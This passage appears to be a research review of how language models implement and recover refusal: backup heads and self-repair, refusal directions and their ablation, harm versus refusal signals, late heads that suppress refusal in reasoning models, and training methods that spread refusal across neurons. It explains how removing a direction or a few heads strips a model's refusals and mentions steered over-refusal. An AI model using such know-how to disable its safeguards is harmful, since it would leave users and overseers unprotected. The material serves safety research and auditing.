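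These results and Gong and colleagues' measurements fit poorly with the idea that the eight GPT-2 backups are silent until needed. As a group, the backups already contributed a little to the margin in the intact model (0.57), and they contributed more after the ablation. "Released opposition" does not describe the group well either, because its contribution was positive before the ablation.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that parts of a network oppose each other during normal operation. The study compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other on ordinary text, with an average similarity of about −0.2.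 Strengthening one layer's output increased the next layer's opposition almost linearly. When a layer's output was removed, the next layer could supply some of what was missing.

The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the name task. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that the compensation they saw after removing a layer may have a separate cause. Their work makes it more plausible that standing opposition is common in language models, but it doesn't show that all self-repair works this way.

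Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out true gating, in which a unit has almost no coupling to the core until an ablation activates it. Their main study covers one task, with the result read from a single token. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. However, the two studies disturbed their models differently, and reversing a signal may not shrink the residual stream as much as deleting a head does.

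### Finding a silent backup

Whatever the mechanism, a unit that matters only after a failure is hard to find by studying an intact network. Gong and colleagues proved that some measurements cannot find it at all. In a simplified version of their example, *q* is 1 when the main part is working and 0 when it is missing, and *b* is the activation of a backup, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. The network's output signal is

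*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

When *q* = 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of *b*, so ablating the backup or changing it slightly has no effect. Methods that estimate a unit's importance from gradients therefore give the backup a value of zero. Neither ablation nor these methods can distinguish it from an irrelevant unit with the same activation. When *q* = 0, the output equals *b*.

The proof covers methods that use a unit's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network, but other evidence can still help. Ahmad and colleagues compared the core's output weights with each later unit's input weights and found that closer alignment went with stronger coupling (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). Weights alone can suggest which units to test, but they did not show whether a unit was a counterweight or a relay.

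Conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues' method, tests every candidate twice. Given a set *S* of main units, it first ablates a candidate *u* in the intact model, and then again in a model that has already lost *S*. The score is

score(*u*) = size of *u*'s effect without *S* − size of *u*'s effect with *S* present.

The size of an effect is the variance of the resulting logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. This variance is then averaged over the prompts. An irrelevant unit scores about zero because it has no effect in either condition. A unit that is equally important in both also scores zero, while a silent backup gets a positive score.

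The score captures interactions that single ablations miss. Suppose that removing a main unit *s* lowers an output by 0.3, removing *u* leaves it unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 2. The interaction between them is

2 − 0.3 − 0 = 1.7.

This is also the effect of removing *u* after *s* has been removed. With three main units, a candidate can have seven such terms: three with one main unit, three with two, and one with all three. Conditional co-ablation measures their combined effect without calculating each term. For GPT-2 small's 141 candidate heads, this takes 284 runs through the test prompts, including one with the intact model and one without the main heads.

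On the name task, the scores separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so random ranking gives 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Ranking heads by the size of their effect after the main heads were removed, without subtracting their earlier effect, gave 0.758.

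The backups are specific to the heads they compensate for, and comparable damage to other heads doesn't expose them. To test this, the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the answer, and overall change to the output. Using these sets in place of the main heads gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Normalisation doesn't explain the result, since holding it fixed raised the AUC to 0.983.

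A high rank doesn't prove that a head carries out any repair, so the team also removed the main heads while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs to keep them from reacting. This lowered the answer margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads improved an existing circuit for the task, meaning a set of units that supposedly carries it out. A circuit should respond to damage as the full model does, so they measured its incompleteness as the difference between the two responses when both lose the main heads. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the main circuit reduced this from 0.47 to 0.24. Ranking heads only by their effect after removal reduced it further, to 0.18, but removing the heads chosen this way resembled removing the real backups much less closely.

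Results beyond the name task are positive but weaker. In 12 further tests of four mechanisms in GPT-2 small, the scores agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The team also applied the method to heads that continue repeated text in eight other models. The heads it selected completed the circuit better than random heads in all eight models, but better than each model's next most obvious candidates in only five.

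Conditional co-ablation also differs from the counterweight study in that it ranks components higher when their effect grows, whichever direction the effect has. The layer 31 neuron in the Mistral table goes from strong opposition to weaker opposition, so its effect shrinks and the method would probably rank it low. The layer 24 neuron's effect grows from almost nothing, so it should rank higher. Finding everything that softens the loss of a part would require looking for both growing effects and weakening opposition.

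### What a single ablation can establish

Suppose an auditor ablates a head that seems to detect harmful requests, and the model's refusal rate falls only from 98% to 97%. This shows only that the model can refuse the tested requests without that head. If the auditor concluded from the small drop that the head has little to do with refusal, they would have to dismiss the three main heads in GPT-2 small as well, since removing those reduces the answer margin by about 11%.

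A developer who wants a smaller model might make a similar mistake by deleting units whose removal has no measurable effect, including a safeguard's backups. The model would still pass its refusal tests because the safeguard's main parts still work, but the safeguard would have less protection against later damage.

A single ablation is poor evidence that a hazard is completely gone, which is what developers most want to show. If a model still lies after losing a suspected source of deception, that source may have been the main one anyway. This could be another reason why turning down "deception" features in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop its lies. If a model does stop lying, other units may still produce lies on untested prompts.

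Ablating units in groups is more informative, but the number of groups grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, which make more than half a million pairs.

Testing only some groups of heads can make a circuit look complete when it isn't. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. Removing random groups or whole classes of heads produced only small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But a search that built groups by repeatedly adding the head that most increased the difference found a difference of 3.09, compared with a margin of 3.56. The circuit already included the eight backup heads at that point.

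Conditional co-ablation narrows the search considerably. Scoring every head in Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU. But someone first has to identify the main units, and the method can miss deeper redundancy. If two silent backups can each completely replace the main units, ablating either backup after the main units are removed changes nothing because the other still works. Both backups therefore score zero, and only ablating them together would reveal them.

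Ablations can also make a unit seem more important than it is. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation may put a model into an internal state that no real input produces, where its behaviour is hard to interpret. In the dose example, setting a neuron to zero did more than remove its signal. If refusals fall after such an ablation, part of the fall might come from a strong push towards compliance. Testers who make a safety claim should therefore report which units they removed, separately and together, what replaced the missing output, and which prompts they used.

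### From names and verdicts to safety features

None of these experiments ablated a safeguard or a hazard. They concern names, facts, true-or-false verdicts, repeated text and the next token of ordinary documents. The true-or-false task comes closest to testing a safety feature, but judging whether a statement is true differs from deciding whether to tell the truth.

Most of the experiments also measure a score for a single token and report averages, but a safeguard has to work on each harmful request, often over a long answer. If self-repair restores 70% of a signal on average, but varies as much between prompts as Rushing and Nanda found, the model may refuse most harmful requests after an ablation and answer the rest. The average recovery does not measure how often the model would answer a harmful request.

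Refusal may also have a different training history. Ahmad and colleagues found the same responses in versions of their models without instruction training, and Patrawala and colleagues saw neighbouring layers begin to oppose each other during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Chat models learn much of their refusal behaviour later, from far fewer examples. Refusal might reuse existing compensating units, or it might have few of its own. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that counterweights could explain partial recovery after someone removes a refusal direction, but they do not test this.

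Here too, the result can depend on whether a head or a direction is removed. In the name task, backup heads compensate for missing heads by writing towards the same answer. If several heads wrote a refusal signal to one direction, the others might write more of it when one head was removed, but removing the direction from every layer would erase this extra output too. Self-repair between heads is therefore compatible with Coalson and Hong's finding that refusal can depend on a single direction.

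## How refusal is stored in ordinary chat models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that a single direction in the residual stream controlled refusal in each of the 13 open chat models tested. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

To estimate the direction, the team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged its activations over each set, and subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this at every layer and at several positions in the text, which gave many candidate directions. They kept the one that strongly affected refusal while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

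Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer after the direction was ablated. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests as well. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information might be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The evidence for sufficiency is strong, but the evidence for necessity varies between models. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of harmful requests in another test set, but with only 4.4% when it also had its default system prompt, a standing set of instructions that includes safety guidelines. Qwen 72B complied with nearly 80% with or without its system prompt. Something besides the direction could apparently still support refusal in Llama-2, although further tests suggested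 that the wording of the prompt was not the whole explanation.

The team's method, subtracting one average from another, always gives a single direction, even if the model uses several. The experiment showed that one direction was enough to control refusal, but it couldn't rule out others.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for other directions using gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to stop refusals without changing how the model answers harmless requests.

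They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has both properties, which they call concept cones. Given directions *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ at right angles to each other, the cone contains every combination

λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. If *b*₁ = (1, 0) and *b*₂ = (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The definition excludes negative values because a negative amount of a refusal direction pushes the model towards compliance.

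The search found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models. To test a cone, the team drew 256 directions from it at random and measured the effect of each. In cones with more dimensions, more of these directions had little effect, and in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model the results became much worse beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams use more numbers per token (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion version). The five dimensions therefore show how large a region the search could find, not how many separate refusal mechanisms the models have.

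Two directions at right angles need not be separate mechanisms, because a later layer can read one and write to the other. Suppose the stream has strength 2 along *v* and strength 1 along a perpendicular direction *r*, and the next layer reads *v* and writes half its strength along *r*. In the intact model, this raises *r* to 2. Ablating *v* before that layer doesn't change *r* directly, but the layer then adds nothing to *r*, which stays at 1. Wollschläger and colleagues saw an effect of this kind, in which ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

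They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ pass if, at every layer considered,

cos(*x*, λ) = cos(*x* without μ, λ) and cos(*x*, μ) = cos(*x* without λ, μ).

Here *x* is the layer's activation in the intact model, and "*x* without μ" is its activation when μ has been removed from that layer and all earlier ones. The cosine measures how strongly the activation expresses a direction. Unlike a right angle, which describes two directions at one point in the network, this test also covers what later layers do with them.

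The team found several directions that came close to passing, each with a much larger effect on refusal than a random direction. Directions later in the list had weaker effects. In the small Gemma model, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the direction from the 2024 method. Combining directions that the 2024 method found at different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is good evidence that the independent directions affect partly different processes.

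This result is weaker evidence that the model normally uses all those processes to refuse. The team trained every direction on the same example answers and refusals, which the model had produced while they manipulated the 2024-style direction. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that sharing examples may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. They also enforced independence at only one position in the text, and only for harmful instructions.

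### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse for reasons other than harm, such as being unable to hear a recording they are asked to transcribe, or lacking details they need to answer a question. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concerned safety or content policy, two concerned things the model cannot do, and two concerned unclear requests. The eleventh was over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one.

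They estimated a direction for each kind from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, they describe cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between the directions as typical. Across all 55 pairs, the median is about 0.57, and the values range from −0.06 (over-refusal and incomplete requests) to 0.92 (hate speech and help with crimes). Estimates of the same direction from different prompts had an average similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between kinds.

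Despite these differences, steering with each direction had almost the same effect. At the highest strength, each one made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect, because differences can't show up when the model refuses nearly everything. At about a third of that strength, refusal of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction. The direction for incomplete requests did not have the same effect in Qwen, where steering with it left the refusal rate at about its starting value of 50%.

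The directions differed more clearly in the style of refusal they produced. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the direction for unsupported requests replied that it had no body. When steered with the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand.

Ablation had less uniform effects. When the team ablated a general safety direction in Gemma, the model stopped refusing the prompts about hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics. But it still refused between 34% and 45% of the incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing requests (humanizing requests treat the model as a person), so those refusals must have relied partly on something other than that direction.

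Directions estimated from a single kind of refusal had even less effect. In Gemma, none of the eleven stopped more than about 14% of refusals across a mixed set of prompts, although adding any one of them triggered refusal almost every time. A behaviour therefore does not necessarily depend on a direction that can cause it. Directions estimated from a mixture of all eleven kinds had a broader but unreliable effect. In the main results, they stopped 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, but in the appendix the averages across five random mixtures were only 35% to 46%.

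Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller parts that the directions share. In three layers of Gemma, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on harmless ones the model answered, and took the top 1,000 for each kind of refusal. In each layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all eleven lists, which suggests a large shared core. The remaining features were more specialised, and included some for transcribing audio and for predicting the future. But the researchers compared ten of the eleven kinds against the same pool of harmless prompts, which may account for part of the overlap.

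### One control and several sources

A small example shows how all these findings can be true at once. Suppose the residual stream consists of two numbers, (*x*, *y*), written by two different components. A later layer adds the numbers, and the model refuses if the total is above 0.5. Harmless requests leave the stream at (0, 0), requests for weapons move it to (1, 0.3), and requests for something the model cannot do move it to (0.3, 1).

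Subtracting averages gives a weapons direction of (1, 0.3) and an inability direction of (0.3, 1). Their cosine similarity is

(1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1) / (1² + 0.3²) = 0.6 / 1.09 ≈ 0.55,

which is close to the median that Joad and colleagues measured. Adding either direction to a harmless request brings the total to 1.3, so both trigger refusal equally well. Their effects differ only when someone ablates them.

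| Ablated part | Total for a weapons request | Total for an impossible request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 (refuses) | 1.3 (refuses) |
| Weapons direction | 0 (answers) | 0.58 (refuses) |
| Inability direction | 0.58 (refuses) | 0 (answers) |
| Shared direction, (1, 1) | 0 (answers) | 0 (answers) |
| Component that writes *x* | 0.3 (answers) | 1.0 (refuses) |
| Component that writes *y* | 1.0 (refuses) | 0.3 (answers) |

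Ablating the shared direction stops both kinds of refusal, because the later layer reads only the sum of *x* and *y*. Different components write *x* and *y*, and neither is responsible for both kinds of refusal, but a researcher who only ablated the direction might conclude that refusal comes from one place. Refusal here has one control, meaning a single direction through which an intervention can change all of it, but more than one source. The sources don't back each other up, so losing the component that writes *x* stops the refusal of weapons requests even though the other component still works.

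The example also has something like a concept cone. Ablating any direction between about 20 and 70 degrees from the *x*-axis stops both refusals, although the later layer reads only one direction. A model can therefore have a wide range of effective directions but a single control. Only a test such as representational independence can provide evidence of more than one control.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that many components of OLMo-3-7B contribute to refusal but a single direction controls it. The most important attention head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' measured contribution to the refusal decision, the top ten accounted for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP blocks supplied a further 38% of everything written at the point of measurement. Yet ablating a single direction reduced refusals on the test set from 25%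 to zero, while the model's moral judgements stayed almost the same. These figures don't show how many of the 67 heads could be removed without affecting refusal, since the other heads might compensate. In studies that Wollschläger and colleagues review, models also became less robust after losing certain safety-critical neurons, so some of the computation may be more concentrated at the level of neurons.

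A bottleneck may explain why one direction has so much control. Just before a model begins its reply, its activations vary much less than they do elsewhere. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that in each of four models they use the equivalent of only 8 to 15 dimensions out of thousands. Signals from many heads have to pass through these few dimensions to affect whether the model refuses.

It is less clear whether refusal has silent backups like those in GPT-2's name task. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest equivalent from before chat training, which suggests that later training built most of it. If so, refusal may have inherited few backups from pretraining. However, Joad and colleagues cite two studies that point the other way. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that models already refuse a substantial number of requests before chat training,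 and Prakash and colleagues (2026) found refusal features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones.

### Recognising harm without refusing

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then decline. The 2024 method could not easily separate these steps, because the harmful instructions were nearly always the ones the model refused. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore studied harmful instructions that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused.

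When the model accepted a harmful instruction, its activations at the instruction's last token were close to those for other harmful instructions. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow every instruction, its activations were closer to those for instructions it was going to answer. The model had encoded the harm, but this did not lead it to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues confirmed the difference by steering. They gave models a harmless instruction followed by a question about whether it could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also found that fine-tuning that reversed a model's refusals had little effect on its internal recognition of harm, which refusal depends on.

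Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the harm and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most alike around layer 12 and almost at right angles in the late layers. They also found that the harm signal could appear while a model was generating harmful content, even when it had not appeared in response to the request, but this was usually too late to change the answer.

Chua and colleagues trained models to activate both directions on harmful requests, while reading the prompt and while writing the response. This reduced the average harmful-compliance rate under misleading prompts by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama and Qwen. The training gives the model a second chance to refuse when a prompt hides the harm. But it also made the two directions more similar, so ablating one might remove more of the other. The study tested only misleading prompts and did not measure this risk.

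The separation is also clearer in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests and copied activations from one request into the other, first all of them and then only the part that carries moral content. In OLMo-3, the moral part reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal, which seemed to depend on a narrower harm signal. With only 42 pairs, the difference between these percentages could still be due to chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral part reproduced 79% of the effect on judgement and 85% of the effect on refusal. Ablating Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.60.

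Most of these studies count refusals without judging the quality of the reply. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) raises this problem for conversations where someone discloses suicidal thoughts. A model that recognises the risk and simply refuses to talk has not necessarily responded safely.

### Where refusal fails in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them another chance to recognise a harmful request but also to abandon a refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that the chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found that GPT-OSS-20B refused all seven benign requests tested when the team inserted reasoning that treated them as harmful, and that inserting reasoning that excused harmful requests reversed six of ten refusals. These small samples from one model suggest that the written reasoning,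 as well as the activations, can carry a refusal decision.

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it to each token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose and then stayed about as high as in well-aligned ones, but it dropped sharply at the few fixed tokens that close the reasoning, just before the answer. Well-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

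The probe may have learned to detect harm rather than an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance came from ordinary conversations. The high scores during the reasoning might then show only that the model had detected that the request was harmful.

Changes in the models' answers are stronger evidence that something suppresses refusal at the end. Yin and colleagues traced much of the drop to a small group of attention heads in the deeper layers. Switching off the 3% of heads that suppressed refusal most brought the harmful-compliance rate below 10%. In these models, repeatedly recognising harm during the reasoning gave little protection, because a few late heads could override it.

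Repairing the problem took little training. The team selected the 700 examples in which the refusal signal fell most between the reasoning and the answer, and fine-tuned two models on them. On one test set, the harmful-compliance rate fell from 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in the other. Training on the full set of about 40,000 examples lowered the rates only slightly further, to 2.5% and 1%.

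## Training refusal to survive the loss of neurons

An ordinary chat model can lose most of its refusals when a small share of its neurons stops working. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored about 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of the neurons. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) used weight transplants to trace refusal mostly to MLP blocks, and layers 8 to 11 stood out in both model families.

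More than one group of neurons may be able to produce refusal. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of ranking neurons. Their top-ranked neurons overlapped little, yet editing either group could make a model refuse. Networks may therefore have spare capacity for refusal that training could develop.

Four methods from 2026 try to make refusal survive the loss of neurons. Each uses an importance score to pick the neurons that refusal relies on most. Three switch those neurons off while training the rest of the network to refuse without them. The earliest, SafeNeuron, freezes them instead.

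### The loss under masking

Let *x* be a harmful request, *y* a refusal made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, and *a* the activations of the MLP neurons. The mask *m* has a 0 for every selected neuron and a 1 for every other neuron. Training then minimises

*L*(masked) = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁; *m* ⊙ *a*),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. This is the usual loss for teaching a model to produce a given text, except that the selected neurons output zero. They can't help to lower the loss, and it sends no gradient to their weights, so only the rest of the network can learn from it.

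Suppose a model's preference for refusing, *r*, is the sum of its neurons' contributions minus 1.5, and the model refuses when *r* is above zero. On a harmful request, one neuron contributes 4 and the others nothing, so *r* = 2.5. If the model makes a single choice between refusing and answering, the loss is ln(1 + *e*⁻ʳ) ≈ 0.08, so training changes very little. Masking the neuron lowers *r* to −1.5 and raises the loss to 1.70. Training then strengthens the other neurons until they too contribute a total of, say, 4. Without the mask, *r* is now 6.5, and the model still refuses if it loses either the original neuron or the newly strengthened ones.

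The extra signal can also cause needless refusals. A harmless request that sounds slightly dangerous might activate every source at a quarter of its strength. The original model then has *r* = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and answers, while the retrained model has *r* = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and refuses. Training on harmless requests can correct this. Chen and colleagues found that many of the neurons that matter most for safety also matter for helpfulness, so masking them can disturb ordinary answers. Training on harmless requests helps with this problem too.

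### How the four methods differ

| Method | Selected neurons during training | Selection | Weights that training can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNeuron | Frozen but still active | Once | All except the frozen neurons |
| Mask2Shield | Off for harmful requests | Once | All |
| NeuronGuard | Off in one of two passes | Every 200 steps | Small added matrices |
| DSA | Off throughout | Once | MLP blocks, about 75% of the total |

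*SafeNeuron* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) freezes the selected neurons during preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Any improvement has to come from other parts of the network. But a frozen neuron still produces its usual output, so the model can keep using it to refuse. In the example, freezing the main neuron would leave the loss at 0.08, so there would be little pressure to build a replacement.

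Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, apply the mask for the first 50 tokens of the response to a harmful request. Each harmful request has a harmless partner, which the model processes without a mask. On the harmless request, the model learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher, a frozen copy of the original model. The combined loss is

5 × *L*(masked) + 0.5 × *L*(teacher),

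where *L*(teacher) is zero if the two models agree exactly. The main experiments used only 600 pairs.

*NeuronGuard* repeats the selection as training proceeds. When new neurons take over refusal, the next selection can pick them too, and the mask then pushes refusal further outwards. The method runs each harmful request twice, with and without the mask, and adds three losses:

*L*(safety) = *L*(normal) + *L*(masked) + *D*(masked, normal).

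The first two train the model to refuse in each condition. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of token probabilities differ and keeps the masked model's output close to the normal output. A model usually learns another task at the same time, and the two goals often pull the weights in opposite directions. When they do, the method picks one of the two updates at random and removes the part that opposes the other.

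Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, call their method distributed safety alignment, or DSA. It masks 8,000 neurons throughout training and applies 15% dropout to the others, on harmful and harmless requests alike. The dropout is there to stop refusal from settling in another small group. If neuron *j* contributes *c*ⱼ to refusal, dropout with probability *p* makes the total vary with variance

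*p*/(1 − *p*) × Σ *c*ⱼ².

A single neuron that contributes 4 gives a variance of 0.176 × 16 ≈ 2.8. Sixteen neurons that contribute 0.25 each give the same total with a variance of about 0.18. High variance raises the loss, so training favours many small contributions. But the formula doesn't depend on which directions the neurons write to, so all sixteen could write to the same one.

### What NeuronGuard's bound assumes

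*NeuronGuard* includes a proof that the method lowers an upper bound on the chance that an attack on the neurons succeeds. Let a layer have *s* safety neurons, let the mask cover a share *c* of them, and let an attacker have probability α of exploiting any one that the mask leaves exposed. The chance that the attacker exploits at least one is

1 − (1 − α)ˢ without the defence, and 1 − (1 − α)⁽¹⁻ᶜ⁾ˢ with it.

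With 50 safety neurons, α = 0.05 and a mask that covers 80% of them, this chance falls from 0.92 to 0.40.

The proof assumes that a simple classifier can separate harmful from harmless activations, and that the mask covers at least some minimum share of the true safety neurons. It also assumes that the attacker can change only safety neurons outside the mask, and only by a limited amount. Small changes in activations must cause only small changes in output. The masked and normal outputs must stay close, which in the example means an average divergence of at most about 0.136. Finally, the attacker's success with each neuron must be independent of success with the others.

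The proof gives little support to redundancy. It assumes that neurons are independent, which is doubtful when they learn together, since anything they share can produce a common-cause failure. It also assumes that the attacker can't reach masked neurons, but the finished model runs without a mask. More seriously, a redundant safeguard fails only when enough copies fail together, but the formula counts a single exploited neuron as a success for the attacker. If training spread refusal from 50 exposed neurons to 200, the formula would therefore give a higher chance of failure.

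The experiments are better evidence. After damage to the selected neurons, an undefended Llama model complied with 89% of harmful requests, while one trained with NeuronGuard complied with 4%. After five rounds of finding and removing whichever neurons had taken over, the NeuronGuard model complied with 9% and the undefended model with 83%. Repeating the selection mattered, because picking the neurons only once, by SafeNeuron's method, left compliance at 29% after a single round of removal.

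### DSA on Qwen2.5-7B

Xie and colleagues ran their most complete test of DSA on Qwen2.5-7B, using 313 harmful requests. For each trained model, they ranked the neurons again and removed about 3,700, so the test did not simply reuse the training mask.

Before the damage, the original model complied with 14 requests and the SafeNeuron and DSA models with none. After the damage, the original complied with 279 (89%), the SafeNeuron model with 183 (58%) and the DSA model with 9 (3%). Testing only the intact models would therefore have revealed almost none of the difference between SafeNeuron and DSA.

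DSA's model could still write useful answers after the damage, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain why it complied less with harmful requests. Its score on grade-school maths went from 80.7% to 81.8%, and its score on science questions went from 62.6% to 61.3%. It also still answered every harmless request in the test. The reported answer rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that this test had only about 40 requests, so it could have missed a small rise in needless refusals.

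Before any damage, DSA also scored higher than the original model on maths (80.7% against 73.6%). The general reasoning examples in the training data may explain the gain, as there is no obvious reason why redundant refusal would improve maths.

Judging mask sizes by harmful compliance alone would be misleading. With 1,000 masked neurons instead of 8,000, the damaged model complied with none of the 313 harmful requests, but it answered only 32.5% of harmless ones. It also complied with 168 harmful requests when Xie and colleagues used another criterion to choose which neurons to remove. They settled on 8,000 masked neurons because that gave the best balance on these tests, so the headline figure of 9 may be slightly optimistic.

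Removing neurons repeatedly is a closer test of redundancy, since refusal might only have moved to a new group of neurons. The team ranked the neurons again after each round and removed those at the top. Harmful compliance rose to 38 of 313 after a total of 7,401 removals and to 39 after 10,191. The small increase between these two counts suggests that many neurons could still support refusal.

In another experiment, the team removed neurons until refusal had weakened by a fixed amount. This took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the DSA model, about 44 times as many. The second figure is very close to the 8,000 neurons in the training mask. This may be a coincidence, or it could mean that the model is protected against about as much damage as it trained under. The fixed amount must be well short of a complete loss of refusal, because so few requests succeeded after 10,191 removals.

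Ying and colleagues found similar robustness in ten models. After damage, the undefended versions complied with between 80 and 279 of the same number of requests, and the Mask2Shield versions with between 1 and 44. They also removed increasing shares of the neurons in a defended Llama-3.2-1B:

| Share of neurons removed | Harmful requests answered, of 313 | Valid outputs, of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 313 |
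| 2% | 11 | 313 |
| 5% | 18 | 213 |
| 10% | 16 | 0 |

The last row is not evidence of safety, because the model had stopped producing meaningful text. The 2% and 5% rows are more useful. With 2% removed, the model answered 11 harmful requests, and all its outputs were still valid. With 5% removed, it answered only 18, and about a third of all outputs were invalid.

### How much of the gain comes from redundancy

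DSA's controls weaken the case that masking and dropout explain its success. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same data with neither technique, and with each one alone. After damage, these three versions complied with 21 to 38 of the 313 requests, which is 12 to 29 more than the full method. The full method reduced compliance from 279 requests to 9. Plain fine-tuning, which made no attempt to spread refusal, achieved at least 241 of that 270-request reduction, or about 89%.

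Plain fine-tuning may by itself have spread refusal across many neurons, since it changed most of the model's weights and used 2,000 harmful prompts. It may instead have strengthened the refusal signal so much that enough remained after neurons were lost. In the small example, raising one neuron's contribution from 4 to 8 would not help if that neuron disappeared, but raising fifty neurons' contributions would protect against losing any ten of them. Counting harmful answers cannot separate the effect of adding sources of refusal from the effect of strengthening them.

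The repeated-damage and fixed-weakening tests could help show how much of the redundancy comes from ordinary training, but Xie and colleagues report no results from them for the plain fine-tuned model. If breaking that model's refusal also required removing thousands of neurons, ordinary training would account for most of the redundancy. If removing a few hundred were enough, masking and dropout would have contributed much more than the single-round test suggests.

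Mask2Shield's controls point the other way:

| Model | No mask | Random mask | Selected mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 220 | 209 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 120 | 103 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 225 | 217 | 4 |

The figures are the number of harmful requests, out of 313, that the model answered after damage. Ying and colleagues compared the selected masks with random masks of the same size and found that the gain depended on which neurons were missing, not just on training with some missing.

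The two sets of controls may differ because the underlying training differed. Mask2Shield used much lighter training, with fewer harmful examples and a learning rate twenty times lower than DSA used on Qwen, though the optimisers also differed. Perhaps heavy refusal training affects many neurons even without a mask, while light training needs a mask to affect neurons beyond those that already produce refusals. Neither group varied the amount of training to test this.

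*NeuronGuard* reports a third pattern. After damage, harmful compliance was 71% when training used only the normal refusal loss, 78% when it added the masked loss without the divergence term, and 4% with the full method. Masking alone therefore did not help there, although it was decisive in Mask2Shield. The evidence is strong that these complete training procedures protect against neuron loss, but much weaker about which ingredient provides the protection.

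### When damage removes a direction

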